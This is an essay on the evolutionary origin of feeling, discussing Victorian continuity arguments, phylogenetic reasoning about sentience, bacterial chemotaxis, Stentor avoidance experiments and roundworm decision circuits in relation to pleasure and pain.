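The most doubtful claim here is that evolution can change feelings so thoroughly. Stanley provides some support for it. He argued that we like sweetness because the sweet things our ancestors ate were mostly good for them. If the only sweet things had been poisons like sugar of lead, we would dislike sweetness as much as we now dislike sourness. Evolution would then have attached pleasure to a different cause, which is a smaller change than producing pleasure in creatures that had felt only pain. But Stanley had to accept that the larger change was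 possible too, because on his account it had happened.

Ginsburg and Jablonka make a related point about living species in *Experiencing*, an article on how conscious animals evolved from unconscious ones. Scientists who study consciousness nearly always study vertebrates, whose consciousness has been evolving for so long that its properties are "highly derived", or much changed from their ancestral form. Later evolution may have joined some abilities and separated others, hiding what was there at the beginning. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore look instead for the transition to the simplest experiencing animals, which they connect with the evolution of a particular kind of learning.

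A highly derived trait may still keep some of its original features, so the awfulness of pain might date back to the first feelings. The genetic code has lasted that well. Biologists think it came from a common ancestor billions of years ago because they have found nearly the same code in one organism after another, including bacteria. Finding it only in humans would have told them very little about its age. Humans are the only organisms whose feelings anybody knows from the inside, so human pain alone is similarly weak evidence of what the first feelings were like.

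The argument would fail if feeling could have begun in only one way. If pleasure and pain necessarily come together, as Stanley told Marshall, then the first creature able to feel one could also feel the other. But we would have to establish this connection by finding out what pleasure and pain are. We can't infer it from the fact that people now have both, because they would have both even if one had come long before the other.

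### The reply from continuity

A premise of the argument so far is that feeling began at some point in the history of life. Some Victorian writers denied this because they thought evolution never produces anything completely new.

William Kingdon Clifford, a mathematician at University College, London, treats the consciousness of other people, and probably of other animals, in *Body and Mind with Other Essays* as something we suppose in addition to the physical facts about them. In January 1878, The Spectator, a London weekly, quoted his view of how far this supposition should extend to simpler organisms. Clifford argued that nervous activity gradually becomes less complex as we pass from complex organisms to simpler ones, and that consciousness seems to do the same. Sea squirts considered alone give us no reason to think them conscious, but nobody can point to a sudden break between them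 and more complex organisms, and Clifford thought it "contrary to all the natural training of our minds" to suppose one. The Spectator complained that he found it very easy to believe "the most wonderful things" after rejecting a good deal for which there was ample evidence.

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), set out the reasoning more fully before attacking it. According to the theory of evolution, everything new is a rearrangement of old material. The atoms in a brain once drifted in a nebula. Consciousness seems to be an exception because it appears partway through. Saying that it was very faint at first does not help, and James compares this to the girl in the novel *Midshipman Easy* who excused her illegitimate baby by saying it was very small. A consistent evolutionist should therefore conclude that "consciousness in some shape must have been present at the very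 origin of things", with a little of it attached to every atom.

If this were right, the simplest organisms would certainly have some consciousness, and so would nonliving matter. But many things develop gradually without having been there from the start. A man can go bald one hair at a time, with no single hair making the difference, and this doesn't mean he was slightly bald all along. If feeling is like baldness, with borderline cases, we should expect no sharp break, and the earliest organisms could still have lacked feeling entirely.

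Feeling, unlike baldness, may have no borderline cases. It is hard to imagine a state that is neither quite felt nor quite unfelt, since even the faintest ache hurts a little. If so, feeling began suddenly, but the body need not have changed suddenly. James mentions a tube whose note gets louder as someone blows harder through it, then abruptly jumps an octave.

Leibniz argued that we could not hear the sea unless we faintly heard every wave. James replied that an ounce may not move a balance at all, even though a pound will move it and each ounce in the pound contributes. The same reply works against the argument from gradual evolution. Each small change in the nervous system may have brought animals closer to feeling without giving them a small amount of it.

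One of Clifford's own examples counts against him. When someone moves a hand quickly towards your face, you blink, and he says that your body does this rather than you. He also says that when a signal travels from eye to hand by the long route, through the outer sheet of the brain, you deliberate about the movement, but when it takes a shorter route through the brain, you know only that something has happened. So within a single person, a simpler nervous process sometimes brings hardly any awareness of what one is doing, rather than a simpler awareness.

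A defender of Clifford could reply that what we know about air and levers explains how tubes and balances behave, whereas nothing we know about matter explains why feeling should begin at any particular point. This difference is real, and James took it seriously. He thought the demand for continuity deserved respect because it had often led scientists in the right direction. His main objection was that attributing consciousness to atoms does not satisfy that demand.

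He asks the reader to imagine giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence. In the same way, a hundred tiny feelings would remain a hundred separate feelings. If a person's experience appeared as well, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, as new as consciousness that arose from ordinary matter. Evolutionists who attribute feeling to atoms to avoid having consciousness appear as something new would therefore still have something new to explain.

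The parts of a brain are connected far more closely than men in a crowd. These connections clearly matter, because cutting the nerve paths between the parts can separate the words a person hears from the rest of his ideas. Someone might raise this as an objection, but James thought it supported his side. If atoms of feeling could join by themselves, he saw no reason why cutting the nerves should stop them.

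If James is right, the connection between the first feeling and ours is weaker than continuity suggests. Even if some single-celled ancestor felt pain, human pain would not be a sum of such cell pains, so examining human pain would not show what the cell's pain was like. Stanley believed that cells and minor nerve centres may have feelings of their own, and he wrote that, roughly speaking, his finger feels pain before he does. If such feelings exist, they may be the nearest thing in us to the first feeling, but by Stanley's own account nobody can observe them.

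Even a continuous history of consciousness could include a time before pleasure and pain. Clifford's *Pamprotopsiquismo*, a Portuguese translation of part of an 1878 essay, is named after the view that much of the world has properties that are precursors of consciousness. These precursors need not be conscious themselves, so life could have had precursors of pleasure and pain for a very long time before any organism felt either.

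### Looking for the lowest mind

The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt (1902), in *Principles of Physiological Psychology*, proposed a more cautious method. He started with human beings, whose minds we know, and worked down through the animals until he no longer found signs of mind. He relied on movement in search of food or a mate as the sign, provided the animal varied it to suit the circumstances and made use of earlier impressions. With this method, one can find the lowest level at which mind is "demonstrably present". Wundt added that whether mind begins lower still is a matter of speculation.

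The caution is sensible, since an organism could feel something without showing it in its movements. But the level Wundt found is less certain than he believed. He put it among single-celled animals, partly because an amoeba sometimes returns to starch grains it came across earlier. The invented learner also varied its movements and used what had happened before, without needing to feel anything, so strictly Wundt had found only the lowest level of a certain kind of behaviour.

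He nevertheless speculated that mind very probably began with life, since living matter has much the same chemistry everywhere and nobody can say where its movements start to be mental. This argument has the same weakness as Clifford's. Living things with much the same chemistry may still differ in whether they have minds, just as a bald scalp and a hairy one may be chemically similar.

The Soviet psychologist A. N. Leontyev (1981), in *The problem of the origin of sensation*, counted Wundt among the biopsychists and disagreed with all of them. He held that mind appeared only after life had been evolving for some time. He also rejected the idea that the first mind was a "hedonic psyche", with a hazy sense of doing well when food was plentiful and badly when it was scarce.

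He argued that life is first of all an interaction between an organism and its environment, and that the organism's inner states develop out of that interaction. Sensitivity to things outside must therefore have come before sensitivity to the organism's own condition. On this view, the first experience was a sensation of something in the environment, and pleasure and pain came later.

Someone can put feeling first without believing that a special inner force drives evolution. Leontyev thought that only a kind of vitalist, who believes in such a force, could do so. His description fits Stanley fairly well, who wrote that pleasure and pain determine the body's functions, not the reverse, and that sense organs result from the mind's own struggles. But an organism that moves about more whenever its energy runs low will tend to leave barren places, even if it cannot sense that they are barren,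 and natural selection could preserve that ability without any such force. The shortage comes from the environment, as Leontyev would insist, but the organism detects it inside its own body.

Even if organisms sensed the outside world first, they may have done so for a long time without being conscious of anything. The first conscious state could then have been an internal one, such as hunger, even though the ability to detect internal states evolved later.

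### What an evolutionary tree can add

Biologists infer the features of extinct ancestors without relying on introspection. They use DNA and other evidence to work out how living species branched off from one another. Then they look for the history that requires the fewest changes to produce the present distribution of a feature. If nearly every species on a branch has a backbone, for example, it is simpler to suppose that their common ancestor had one than that each species acquired one separately.

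A small evolutionary tree of six animal groups shows how this might work for sentience. Jellyfish branched off first, then vertebrates. The remaining lineage split into molluscs (octopuses and clams) and a branch that led to insects and roundworms. Suppose, only for this example, that vertebrates, octopuses and insects are sentient, but the other three groups are not, and neither was the common ancestor of all six.

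Sentience could have arisen once, in the common ancestor of every group except jellyfish. Clams and roundworms must then have lost it, which makes one gain and two losses. Sentience could also have arisen separately in vertebrates, octopuses and insects, which makes three gains. Both histories involve three changes, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer either.

A biologist could break the tie by assuming that sentience is easier to lose than to gain. If a gain counts for *g* and a loss for *l*, the history with one origin totals *g* + 2*l* and the history with three origins totals 3*g*, so a single origin is simpler whenever *l* is smaller than *g*. But nobody knows how hard it is to evolve sentience. It may be harder to evolve than to lose, as complicated organs often are; many cave animals, for example, have lost their eyes. Or perhaps any nervous system of a certain kind produces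 sentience, and such nervous systems have evolved several times.

The answer also depends on which living animals are sentient. The table counts every gain and loss equally.

| Groups assumed to be sentient | Changes if sentience arose once | Changes if it arose separately |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates, octopuses and insects | 3 | 3 |
| Vertebrates, octopuses, insects and roundworms | 2 | 3 |
| Vertebrates and octopuses | 3 | 2 |

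In the row that includes roundworms, only clams have lost sentience, so a single origin is simpler. In the row without insects, two separate origins are simpler. A mistake about one group can therefore break the tie in either direction. The count also depends on whether the common ancestor was sentient. If it was, sentience arose once before the tree begins, and jellyfish, clams and roundworms each lost it. In the first row, that makes four changes, only one more than the simplest histories.

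Biologists can correct mistakes of this kind fairly easily when they study visible features. Jellyfish have a nerve net, a loose mesh of nerve cells without a brain. Ginsburg and Jablonka report that the acoelomorphs, a group of small flatworms, have a diffuse nervous system that shares basic characteristics with the nerve net, and that biologists regard the nerve net as an ancient trait. Biologists can check the resemblance under a microscope.

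Researchers cannot observe sentience in animals directly, so they infer it from markers, such as the way an animal trades off harm against reward. An evolutionary tree based on these markers shows at most how the markers evolved. A marker may be much older than sentience if animals can have it without feeling anything, or younger if they can feel without having it.

The choice of markers can also make the reasoning circular. Researchers tend to choose traits that accompany feeling in humans and other mammals, since those are the animals they are most sure can feel. They then count other animals with these traits as sentient, and infer that the common ancestor had the traits too. The ancestor will therefore seem to have felt much as mammals do. Stanley had the same problem more directly, because he looked for the first feeling in his own drowsiness.

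We can't assume that a simple living animal feels what the ancestor felt. Ginsburg and Jablonka point out that jellyfish and their relatives are a sister group of insects and vertebrates, not their direct ancestors. The two lines share an ancestor and have been evolving separately for equally long. If jellyfish feel nothing, that ancestor may have felt nothing either, or jellyfish may have lost an ability that it had.

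A list of which animals are sentient, even if complete and correct, would show at most roughly where on the evolutionary tree sentience arose, not what the first feeling was like. To find out whether pain came before pleasure, biologists would have to record the two separately, and they would need living animals that feel only one. Perhaps there are none, because every animal that felt only pain died out or left descendants that could also feel pleasure. If sentience arose three times, each origin also had its own first feeling, which may have been pain in the ancestors of vertebrates and pleasure in the ancestors of octopuses.

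## Single cells: the bacterium and Stentor

Biologists can study living single cells down to their molecules, which they can't do with the ancestor in which feeling began. They know *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, especially well. It is born with tendencies to approach some chemicals and avoid others, and biologists can name the proteins that keep it moving towards food and away from harm. If those movements depended on pleasure or pain, we might expect to find a gap in the chain of proteins that only a feeling could fill.

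### How a bacterium steers

*E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments on its surface. When the motors at their base turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that drives the cell forwards, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles until it points in a new direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, a run lasts about one second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

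*E. coli* finds food by comparing the food concentration around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago. It swims, then tumbles and sets off in a new random direction. It tumbles less often while the food concentration is rising, so it swims for longer when it happens to be heading towards food. The cell cannot deliberately turn towards food because it cannot detect which side the food is on. According to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, most bacteria are too small to sense a difference in concentration between their two ends.

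Suppose a bacterium in a narrow tube can swim only towards food or away from it. Its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away, and each is followed by a 0.1-second tumble. One run each way, with the tumbles, takes 2.7 seconds and brings the cell closer by the distance it swims in half a second. It therefore approaches the food at a little under a fifth of its swimming speed without steering.

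*Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the proteins that make the good runs longer.

1. Receptors that span the cell's membrane bind to chemicals outside. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor, each sensitive to different things.
2. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it picks up phosphate groups, which are small chemical tags, and passes them to a protein called CheY.
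3. CheY with a phosphate attached binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, soon removes the phosphate and ends the tumble.
4. When an attractant such as food binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues for longer.

Repellents have the opposite effect. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* reports that a cell swimming into a rising concentration of repellent is more likely to tumble, and so to leave in another direction.

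Two more enzymes provide the memory. CheR attaches methyl groups, another kind of chemical tag, to the receptors, and CheB removes them. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more it stimulates CheA. When food arrives, CheA's activity drops at once. CheB depends on phosphate from CheA, so it now removes fewer methyl groups, while CheR keeps adding them. The methyl groups build up until they cancel the effect of the food, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again.

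This build-up takes time, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while the chemicals bound to the receptors reflect the concentration now. CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two. According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the cell can respond when the share of occupied receptors changes by about one part in a thousand.

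### Better and worse without a fixed zero

Because the methyl groups always catch up, the bacterium stops responding to a constant level of food, however high. Biologists call this adaptation. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how adaptation affects the cell's signal. Suppose the signal is the current food concentration minus the concentration to which the cell has adapted, and that three bacteria have just arrived in water with a food concentration of 15.

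| Concentration the cell has adapted to | Concentration now | Signal | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | +5 | Tumbles less |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | Tumbles at its usual rate |
| 20 | 15 | −5 | Tumbles more |

All three cells are in the same water, but the first responds as if things were going well and the third as if they were going badly. A few seconds later, all three will tumble at the usual rate. The signal therefore indicates whether things are getting better or worse, but no concentration of food counts as good or bad in itself. (Other processes in the cell do depend on how much food there is, but they don't steer it from moment to moment.)

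If the bacterium felt something that matched this signal, it would be hard to say whether the feeling was pleasure or pain. More food and less repellent both lower CheA's activity, so the cell responds to gaining something good and to escaping something bad in the same way. The amount of CheY with phosphate attached can rise or fall but cannot go below nothing. One could think of it as a discomfort that never quite stops and that food relieves, which would suit Schopenhauer's view of pleasure. One could equally think of the usual rate of tumbling as neutral, with pleasure on one side of it and pain on the other. The chemistry and the swimming would be identical. (Programs that learn from reward raise the same difficulty.)

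The bacterium fits some accounts of pleasure better than the blank organism did. It has tendencies that its surroundings can help or hinder. Its signal may also count as a simple representation of value, because it guides movement and can be wrong. For example, the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swims towards GABA, a substance released by plant roots, which helps it find roots to colonise. An experimenter could presumably attract it with GABA in a dish with no roots, where the signal would be wrong. But on these accounts the bacterium would have felt valence only if it were conscious, and so far nothing in its chemistry suggests that it is.

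### Jennings's trumpet-shaped cell

*E. coli* has essentially one response, which it uses more or less often, but *Stentor roeseli* has several. *Stentor* is also a single cell, shaped like a trumpet and large enough to see with the naked eye. It usually anchors itself to bits of dead algae with a holdfast of mucus. Rows of tiny beating hairs called cilia draw a whirlpool of water and food into its mouth. It can eat rotifers, which are animals with about a thousand cells and a nervous system.

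In the early twentieth century, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings used a pipette to squirt carmine, a red powder, at the mouths of these cells. He reported that a cell first bends away. If the powder keeps coming, the cell reverses its cilia to drive water out of its mouth, which Science News compares to spitting. If that fails, it contracts sharply onto its holdfast. Finally, it pulls loose and swims away.

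This seems more like annoyance than anything *E. coli* does. The cell tries one response after another, roughly from the least disruptive to the most, much as a person pestered by a wasp might. Jennings's results attracted wide interest, but psychologists later stopped believing them. In 1967, two psychologists reported that they had tried to repeat his work and failed. They could not obtain *Stentor roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, a related species that prefers to swim. Their cells swam off whenever the carmine arrived.

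Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the right species, using cells collected from a pond near Manchester. Carmine rarely affected these cells, so after trying several other materials they settled on tiny plastic beads in water containing sodium azide, a poisonous preservative. They delivered the beads in pulses through a fine glass needle and filmed the cells under a microscope, making 57 recordings over eighteen days of experiments. They gave each new pulse when the cell seemed to have returned to rest, rather than on a fixed schedule.

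They saw all four of Jennings's responses, but few cells went through the whole sequence. Many skipped a step or went back to an earlier one. To find out whether there was any order, Dexter and colleagues asked what would happen if each pattern had a 50% chance of appearing in any given cell. It would then appear in about 22 of the 44 cells, give or take 3 or 4.

| Pattern | Cells that showed it | Distance from 22, in standard deviations |
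|---|---|---|
| The cell contracted before it detached | 44 of 44 | 6.6 |
| The cell bent or changed its cilia before it detached | 30 of 44 | 2.4 |
| The cell bent or changed its cilia before it first contracted | 40 of 44 | 5.4 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because a common response will often appear before the cell detaches even if the responses come in random order. The last row is harder to explain this way. Contraction was the more frequent response, so if the order were random it should, if anything, have tended to come first. Dexter and colleagues therefore had good evidence that Jennings was right about the order, at least as a tendency.

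They acknowledge some weaknesses in their experiment. They didn't set aside time to watch each cell undisturbed, but in the footage from before the first pulse, they found one of the four responses in 10 of 70 cases. They couldn't always tell whether a cell was responding to the latest pulse or to preservative that had built up over several pulses. Bending was also hard to identify because a resting cell may already be bent.

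### How much the cells differed

The differences between cells were large, though Jennings did not discuss them. One cell contracted twenty times after a single pulse and never detached, while others contracted once and left. In a rare case where the same pulse reached two cells, they responded differently.

Dexter and colleagues found that the number of cells still attached fell by about half with each contraction, as if a cell had a 50% chance of detaching each time it contracted. According to their published list, 25 of the 44 cells that detached did so after one contraction, and 9 of the remaining 19 did so after a second. With a 50% chance each time, the expected numbers would be 22 and then 9.5.

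The comparison to a coin flip describes only the cells that detached. About twenty-five others did not detach during filming, though some of them contracted many times. Including them would bring the average chance of detaching after a contraction below one half. Perhaps some individuals are more inclined to stay than others.

Because each choice is like the toss of a fair coin, a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to leave next than one that has contracted once. If the cell grew steadily more distressed and left when it could bear no more, we would expect the chance of leaving to rise with each contraction. This removes one reason for thinking that the cell leaves because its suffering has built up, but it doesn't show that the cell feels nothing. A person with a constant headache might also get up and leave at an unpredictable moment.

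We can also imagine a cell producing the sequence without feeling. Suppose each pulse raises the level of some chemical in the cell. A little makes the cell bend, more reverses the cilia, and a large amount makes the cell contract. Each contraction then has an even chance of loosening the holdfast. Nobody has shown that *Stentor* works like this. Dexter and colleagues suggest that the cell's membrane, which can produce electrical signals rather like those of nerve cells, is probably one part of the mechanism. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* (2023), a review that covers such cells, reports that the mechanisms behind their more complex behaviour are generally still unclear.

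### The case that every cell feels

Dexter and colleagues write about decisions but make no claim about feelings. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška, by contrast, argue that all living things, and only living things, are conscious, and that even bacteria find their experiences good or bad. Their theory, the cellular basis of consciousness, is a form of biopsychism, and it would complicate any policy of protecting whatever can feel.

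Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) report in *The CBC theory and its entailments* that bacteria learn, remember, find their way, make decisions, cooperate and take risks for other cells in their colony. They find it inconceivable that a collection of unthinking mechanisms could do all this, because each ability would have had to evolve separately. They argue that a single assumption, that the first cells were sentient, explains all of these abilities.

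But sentience would add to what has to evolve, because a sentient bacterium would still need receptors, CheA, CheY, motors and a way of adding and removing methyl groups.

Some of the behaviour is also less impressive than it sounds. In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) find no convincing evidence that bacteria can learn to associate one thing with another. Some bacteria do prepare for one change when they detect another, but they can inherit this response without having to learn it. Where oxygen and temperature tend to change together, for example, natural selection can favour mutations that link a cell's responses to the two.

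*Debunking a myth* (2020), a critique of claims that plants are conscious, adds that defenders of the theory wrongly assume a cell must either be conscious or behave like a robot with fixed responses. *Stentor* illustrates a third possibility, since its behaviour is flexible and varies from cell to cell but could still come from chemistry that involves no feeling.

Reber and colleagues' second argument is that if consciousness began in some animal with a nervous system, that animal's parents were not conscious, and they think nobody has explained how nerve cells could have made the difference. They prefer to place the origin of consciousness at the beginning of life. Clifford had a similar reason for extending consciousness to the simplest organisms, and James's replies to such arguments apply here too. Reber and colleagues admit that they face a version of the same problem, because they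 must explain how molecules that felt nothing formed a cell that could feel. They suggest that feeling arises from the cell's membrane, sensors and internal skeleton working together. These structures help explain how a cell detects things and responds to them, but it is still unclear why this should feel like anything.

Reber and colleagues deliberately use "sentience", "consciousness" and "cognition" as loose synonyms. Robinson and colleagues object that something can process information without experiencing anything. That distinction matters a great deal for the bacterium, which certainly processes information. Treating the terms as synonyms makes evidence that a cell remembers the last few seconds seem like evidence that it can suffer.

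Robinson and colleagues also repeat a less successful objection, that nerve cells cannot each be conscious because the nervous system does many things unconsciously, such as controlling reflexes. But the nerve cells in your spine might have experiences that you don't share, as Stanley supposed.

### Whether a full mechanism leaves room for feeling

The most serious objection to the theory is that biologists can already explain *E. coli*'s behaviour through chemistry. Robinson and colleagues point out that a fairly simple set of equations for a few chemical reactions describes how the bacterium steers, even when signals conflict. Two cells behave differently because the amount of each protein they contain varies by chance. Robinson and colleagues conclude that this leaves "no place for consciousness or volitional decisions". Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, similarly holds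 that the molecular systems of single-celled organisms fully explain their behaviour, and counts both *E. coli* and *Stentor* as sensing but not sentient.

This claim goes beyond what biologists know about *Stentor*, because they haven't yet worked out its mechanism. Their ignorance isn't evidence of feeling either. A century ago, they knew nothing of CheA, and the bacterium's movements must have seemed just as mysterious.

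Defenders of cellular sentience can reply that a brain could also be explained by its mechanism. Physiologists can already follow signals from a burnt finger to the spine and back to the muscles that pull the hand away. If they eventually did the same for everything the brain does, nobody would conclude that burns had never hurt. Reber and colleagues come close to this reply when they complain that nobody has identified what nerve cells do to create consciousness that other cells cannot.

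This reply is right that if a mechanism produces pain, finding the mechanism doesn't show that there is no pain. Robinson and colleagues should not say that the equations leave no place for it. But people knew that burns hurt long before they knew about nerves, so a theory of the brain has to account for the hurting. By contrast, nobody knows independently that bacteria feel. Reber and colleagues propose feeling to explain what bacteria do, and the proteins already explain the movements of *E. coli*. These proteins could also produce a feeling, but the movements no longer give us a reason to think so.

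Robinson and colleagues also argue that consciousness needs a brain, because injuries to certain parts of the human brain remove consciousness and electrical stimulation of the brain can cause sensations. This is strong evidence that humans need a brain to be conscious, but weaker evidence about other organisms. People suffocate when their lungs fail, yet most fish take in oxygen without lungs. Robinson and colleagues also write that all the standard theories restrict consciousness to animals with brains. But by their own summary, integrated information theory, one of the theories they list, attributes some consciousness even to simple non-living systems.

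### Anaesthetics, plants and cells

Another argument for cellular sentience relies on anaesthetics. According to *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025), ether stops a plant from responding without killing its cells, and experimenters have anaesthetised single cells too. Since anaesthetics make people unconscious, perhaps plants and cells also have some consciousness that the drugs take away.

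Reber and colleagues ask why a species would evolve and devote resources to systems that respond to anaesthetics if it had no experiences. Many medical anaesthetics come from plants, and the researchers believe that plants produce some of these substances when wounded or under stress. They ask why a plant would do this if it felt nothing.

The first question assumes that plants evolved their sensitivity to anaesthetics for a purpose. People are very sensitive to carbon monoxide, but only because it happens to bind to the protein in blood that carries oxygen. Plants' sensitivity to anaesthetics may be a similar accident. Robinson and colleagues list the main targets of these drugs in humans, including channels that let charged particles through cell membranes, receptors for certain chemical signals, and the tiny tubes that help give cells their shape. Plant cells have these parts too. A drug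 that interferes with them will disturb whatever the cell uses them for, whether or not the cell feels anything.

Robinson and colleagues answer the question about wounded plants differently. Plants make substances such as cocaine, nicotine and morphine mainly as defences against animals and infections. They store these in sealed compartments or special cells and release them when an animal bites through. By then the damaged cell is dead, and barriers protect the living cells around it. Robinson and colleagues add that plants lack the targets through which these substances could relieve pain. The opium poppy's morphine affects the animal that eats it, so we can't infer from it what the poppy feels.

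Anaesthetics are good evidence about consciousness in people because patients can describe what they noticed before and after the operation. Doctors don't rely on stillness alone, because a drug can stop someone moving without making them unconscious. With a plant, stillness is all anyone can observe, and a plant under ether would stop responding whether the drug had removed an experience or only blocked the signals that make its leaves move.

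### Whether bacteria felt pain first

In *A (Really) Brief History of Knowledge*, the philosopher Colin McGinn suggests that consciousness began with pain, which warns an organism of damage. He thinks pain was also the first kind of knowledge, since an organism in pain knows something about the state of its body. In his account, pleasure came later, perhaps as a modification of pain, and early bacteria felt both.

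It is unclear how seriously McGinn means this about bacteria. In *Pain, Consciousness, and Morality*, he writes that the first creatures to feel pain lived in a painful world, "unlike plants and bacteria". When a reader of the first essay asked why pain should have come before pleasure, he called the idea a speculation and explained that an organism must avoid danger to survive, while approaching good things is less vital.

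His reason has the same weakness as Stanley's, since finding food can be as urgent as avoiding harm. It also fits *E. coli* poorly, because the bacterium uses the same proteins to approach food and to avoid harm, so nothing in this system suggests that avoiding came first.

McGinn also argues for starting with pain because he thinks it is both vital and necessarily conscious, whereas an organism can process a great deal of other information unconsciously. But an organism stays alive by detecting harm and getting away from it, and *E. coli* can do both through CheA and CheY. McGinn would have to show that pain adds something useful to the detection.

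More generally, a bacterium that felt pain would look the same to us as one that felt nothing. If you thought there was a one in twenty chance that bacteria feel pain, watching them tumble away from a repellent shouldn't change your estimate. You would expect them to do this if they feel pain, and just as much if they feel nothing but have the proteins described above. Avoidance should raise your estimate only if it is more likely in a creature that feels than in one that doesn't, and nobody has found a reason to think this is true of *E. coli*.

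This argument doesn't change the starting figure of one in twenty, which people set very differently. Someone who expects life and feeling to go together may start much higher, while someone who thinks feeling needs a brain may start close to zero. Reber and colleagues themselves say that consciousness is private and "unsuited to outside measurement". If so, observing bacteria more closely is unlikely to make the two sides agree.

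### Recent claims about valence in cells

Work from 2025 and 2026 often attributes valence to single cells, and some of it also uses the word "sentience". Most of this work describes only functional valence.

In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, a September preprint, Page (2026) lists valence among six operations that every adaptive system must perform. He defines valence as giving an input a positive or negative weight, so that the system approaches what helps it and avoids what harms it. He finds "rudimentary valence" in single cells, whose receptors distinguish helpful chemicals from harmful ones, and extends the idea to machines. His definition doesn't require a system to feel anything. *E. coli* easily meets this definition, although whether its signal is positive or negative depends on where it has just been.

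Dicks, Pohl and Botha (2026), in *Bacterial Sentience Is Determined by the Stochastic, Chaotic, and Deterministic Behavior*, argue that bacteria are conscious, but they define bacterial sentience as the ability to respond to stimuli and to reactions inside the cell by turning genes on or off. Bacteria are certainly sentient by that definition, but they might still feel nothing. Dicks and colleagues also reply to Robinson and colleagues that bacteria do not rely only on simple chains like the one from CheA to CheY, because the random and chaotic movement of particles inside the cell matters too. This movement may make a bacterium's behaviour harder to predict, but it gives no reason to think that the bacterium feels anything.

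*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) uses both senses of valence in one definition of sentience. It first defines sentience as the capacity for valenced responses, which bacteria have when they avoid toxins and approach nutrients, and then refers to subjective experience. Bacteria meet the definition if such responses are enough, though this establishes only functional valence. Avoiding toxins doesn't show that they meet it if subjective experience is also required.

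According to *Consciousness at sea* (2025), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to think that evaluations must always be felt. He gives bacteria as an example of organisms that seem to evaluate things without being conscious. He suggests that evaluation becomes feeling only in creatures that can learn to connect many different actions with their results. This would exclude *E. coli*, which is born with its one way of responding to better and worse, and probably *Stentor*, whose sequence of responses Dexter and colleagues distinguish from conditioning. The invented organism that learned to stretch towards the light would be a harder case, because it learned from the results of its actions but had only two actions to choose from.

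## A worm with 302 neurons, compared with a bee

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long that lives in rotting plants and eats bacteria. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them using electron microscopes. In some cases they can follow a signal from the neuron that detects a chemical to the muscles that move the worm, which nobody can yet do for *Stentor* or for a human.

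A bumblebee's brain has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and scientists understand its wiring much less well than the worm's. But bees pass some tests for sentience that worms fail or pass only in a weaker form.

### How the worm backs away

A pair of neurons in the worm's head, called ASH, responds to many harmful things, including copper and water sugary enough to dry the worm out. ASH excites the neurons that make the worm crawl backwards, both directly and through other neurons. Another pair, AWA, responds to diacetyl, a buttery-smelling chemical that is usually a sign of food nearby. AWA's signals keep the worm crawling forwards.

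Dopamine and serotonin, which people often associate with pleasure and mood, change how strongly the worm reacts. According to *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*, a 2025 review, food raises the worm's dopamine, which makes the ASH neurons more sensitive to copper, so the worm avoids copper more strongly when food is around. But dopamine also weakens the worm's avoidance of octanol, a smelly alcohol, through a different receptor, so it isn't simply the worm's pleasure signal.

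*Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli* (2025) reports that hungry worms avoid a pheromone that normally makes worms disperse, but stop avoiding it when experimenters mix it with food extract. This change depends on serotonin. Hunger reverses the response to some other stimuli, an effect that Rengarajan, Yankura and colleagues studied with carbon dioxide in *Feeding state sculpts a circuit for sensory valence in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2019). A chemical's functional valence therefore depends partly on the worm's state.

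### Crossing a barrier for food

Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, tested how worms respond when food and danger lie in the same direction. They drew a ring of concentrated fructose, one centimetre across, on a plate of agar jelly, and put two drops of diacetyl outside it. Then they placed ten worms in the middle and counted how many left the ring within fifteen minutes.

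When the ring contained fructose at 2 moles per litre (2 M), about 30% of worms crossed it without diacetyl present, and 80% crossed it with diacetyl present. At 3 M, well-fed worms stayed inside despite the diacetyl. Fifteen minutes without food made no difference, but worms were more likely to cross the 3 M ring after an hour without food, and more likely still after five hours.

Rats behave similarly. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe an experiment in which thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a sweet drink. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer and when the drink was sweeter, and small changes in either made small differences to how much they drank. Michel Cabanac, one of the experimenters, concluded that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rats kept drinking for as long as the whole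 experience felt good on balance. His conclusion is plausible for rats partly because their brains are so much like ours. The drinking alone would be much weaker evidence for it.

In the worm, Ghosh and colleagues could trace how hunger changes the decision. When ASH detects fructose, its signals reach a pair of neurons called RIM, which release a chemical called tyramine. Tyramine travels back to ASH and makes it more sensitive, so the barrier deters the worm more. Hunger suppresses this loop. Mutant worms that couldn't make tyramine crossed the 3 M ring even when well fed, although they avoided it normally without diacetyl.

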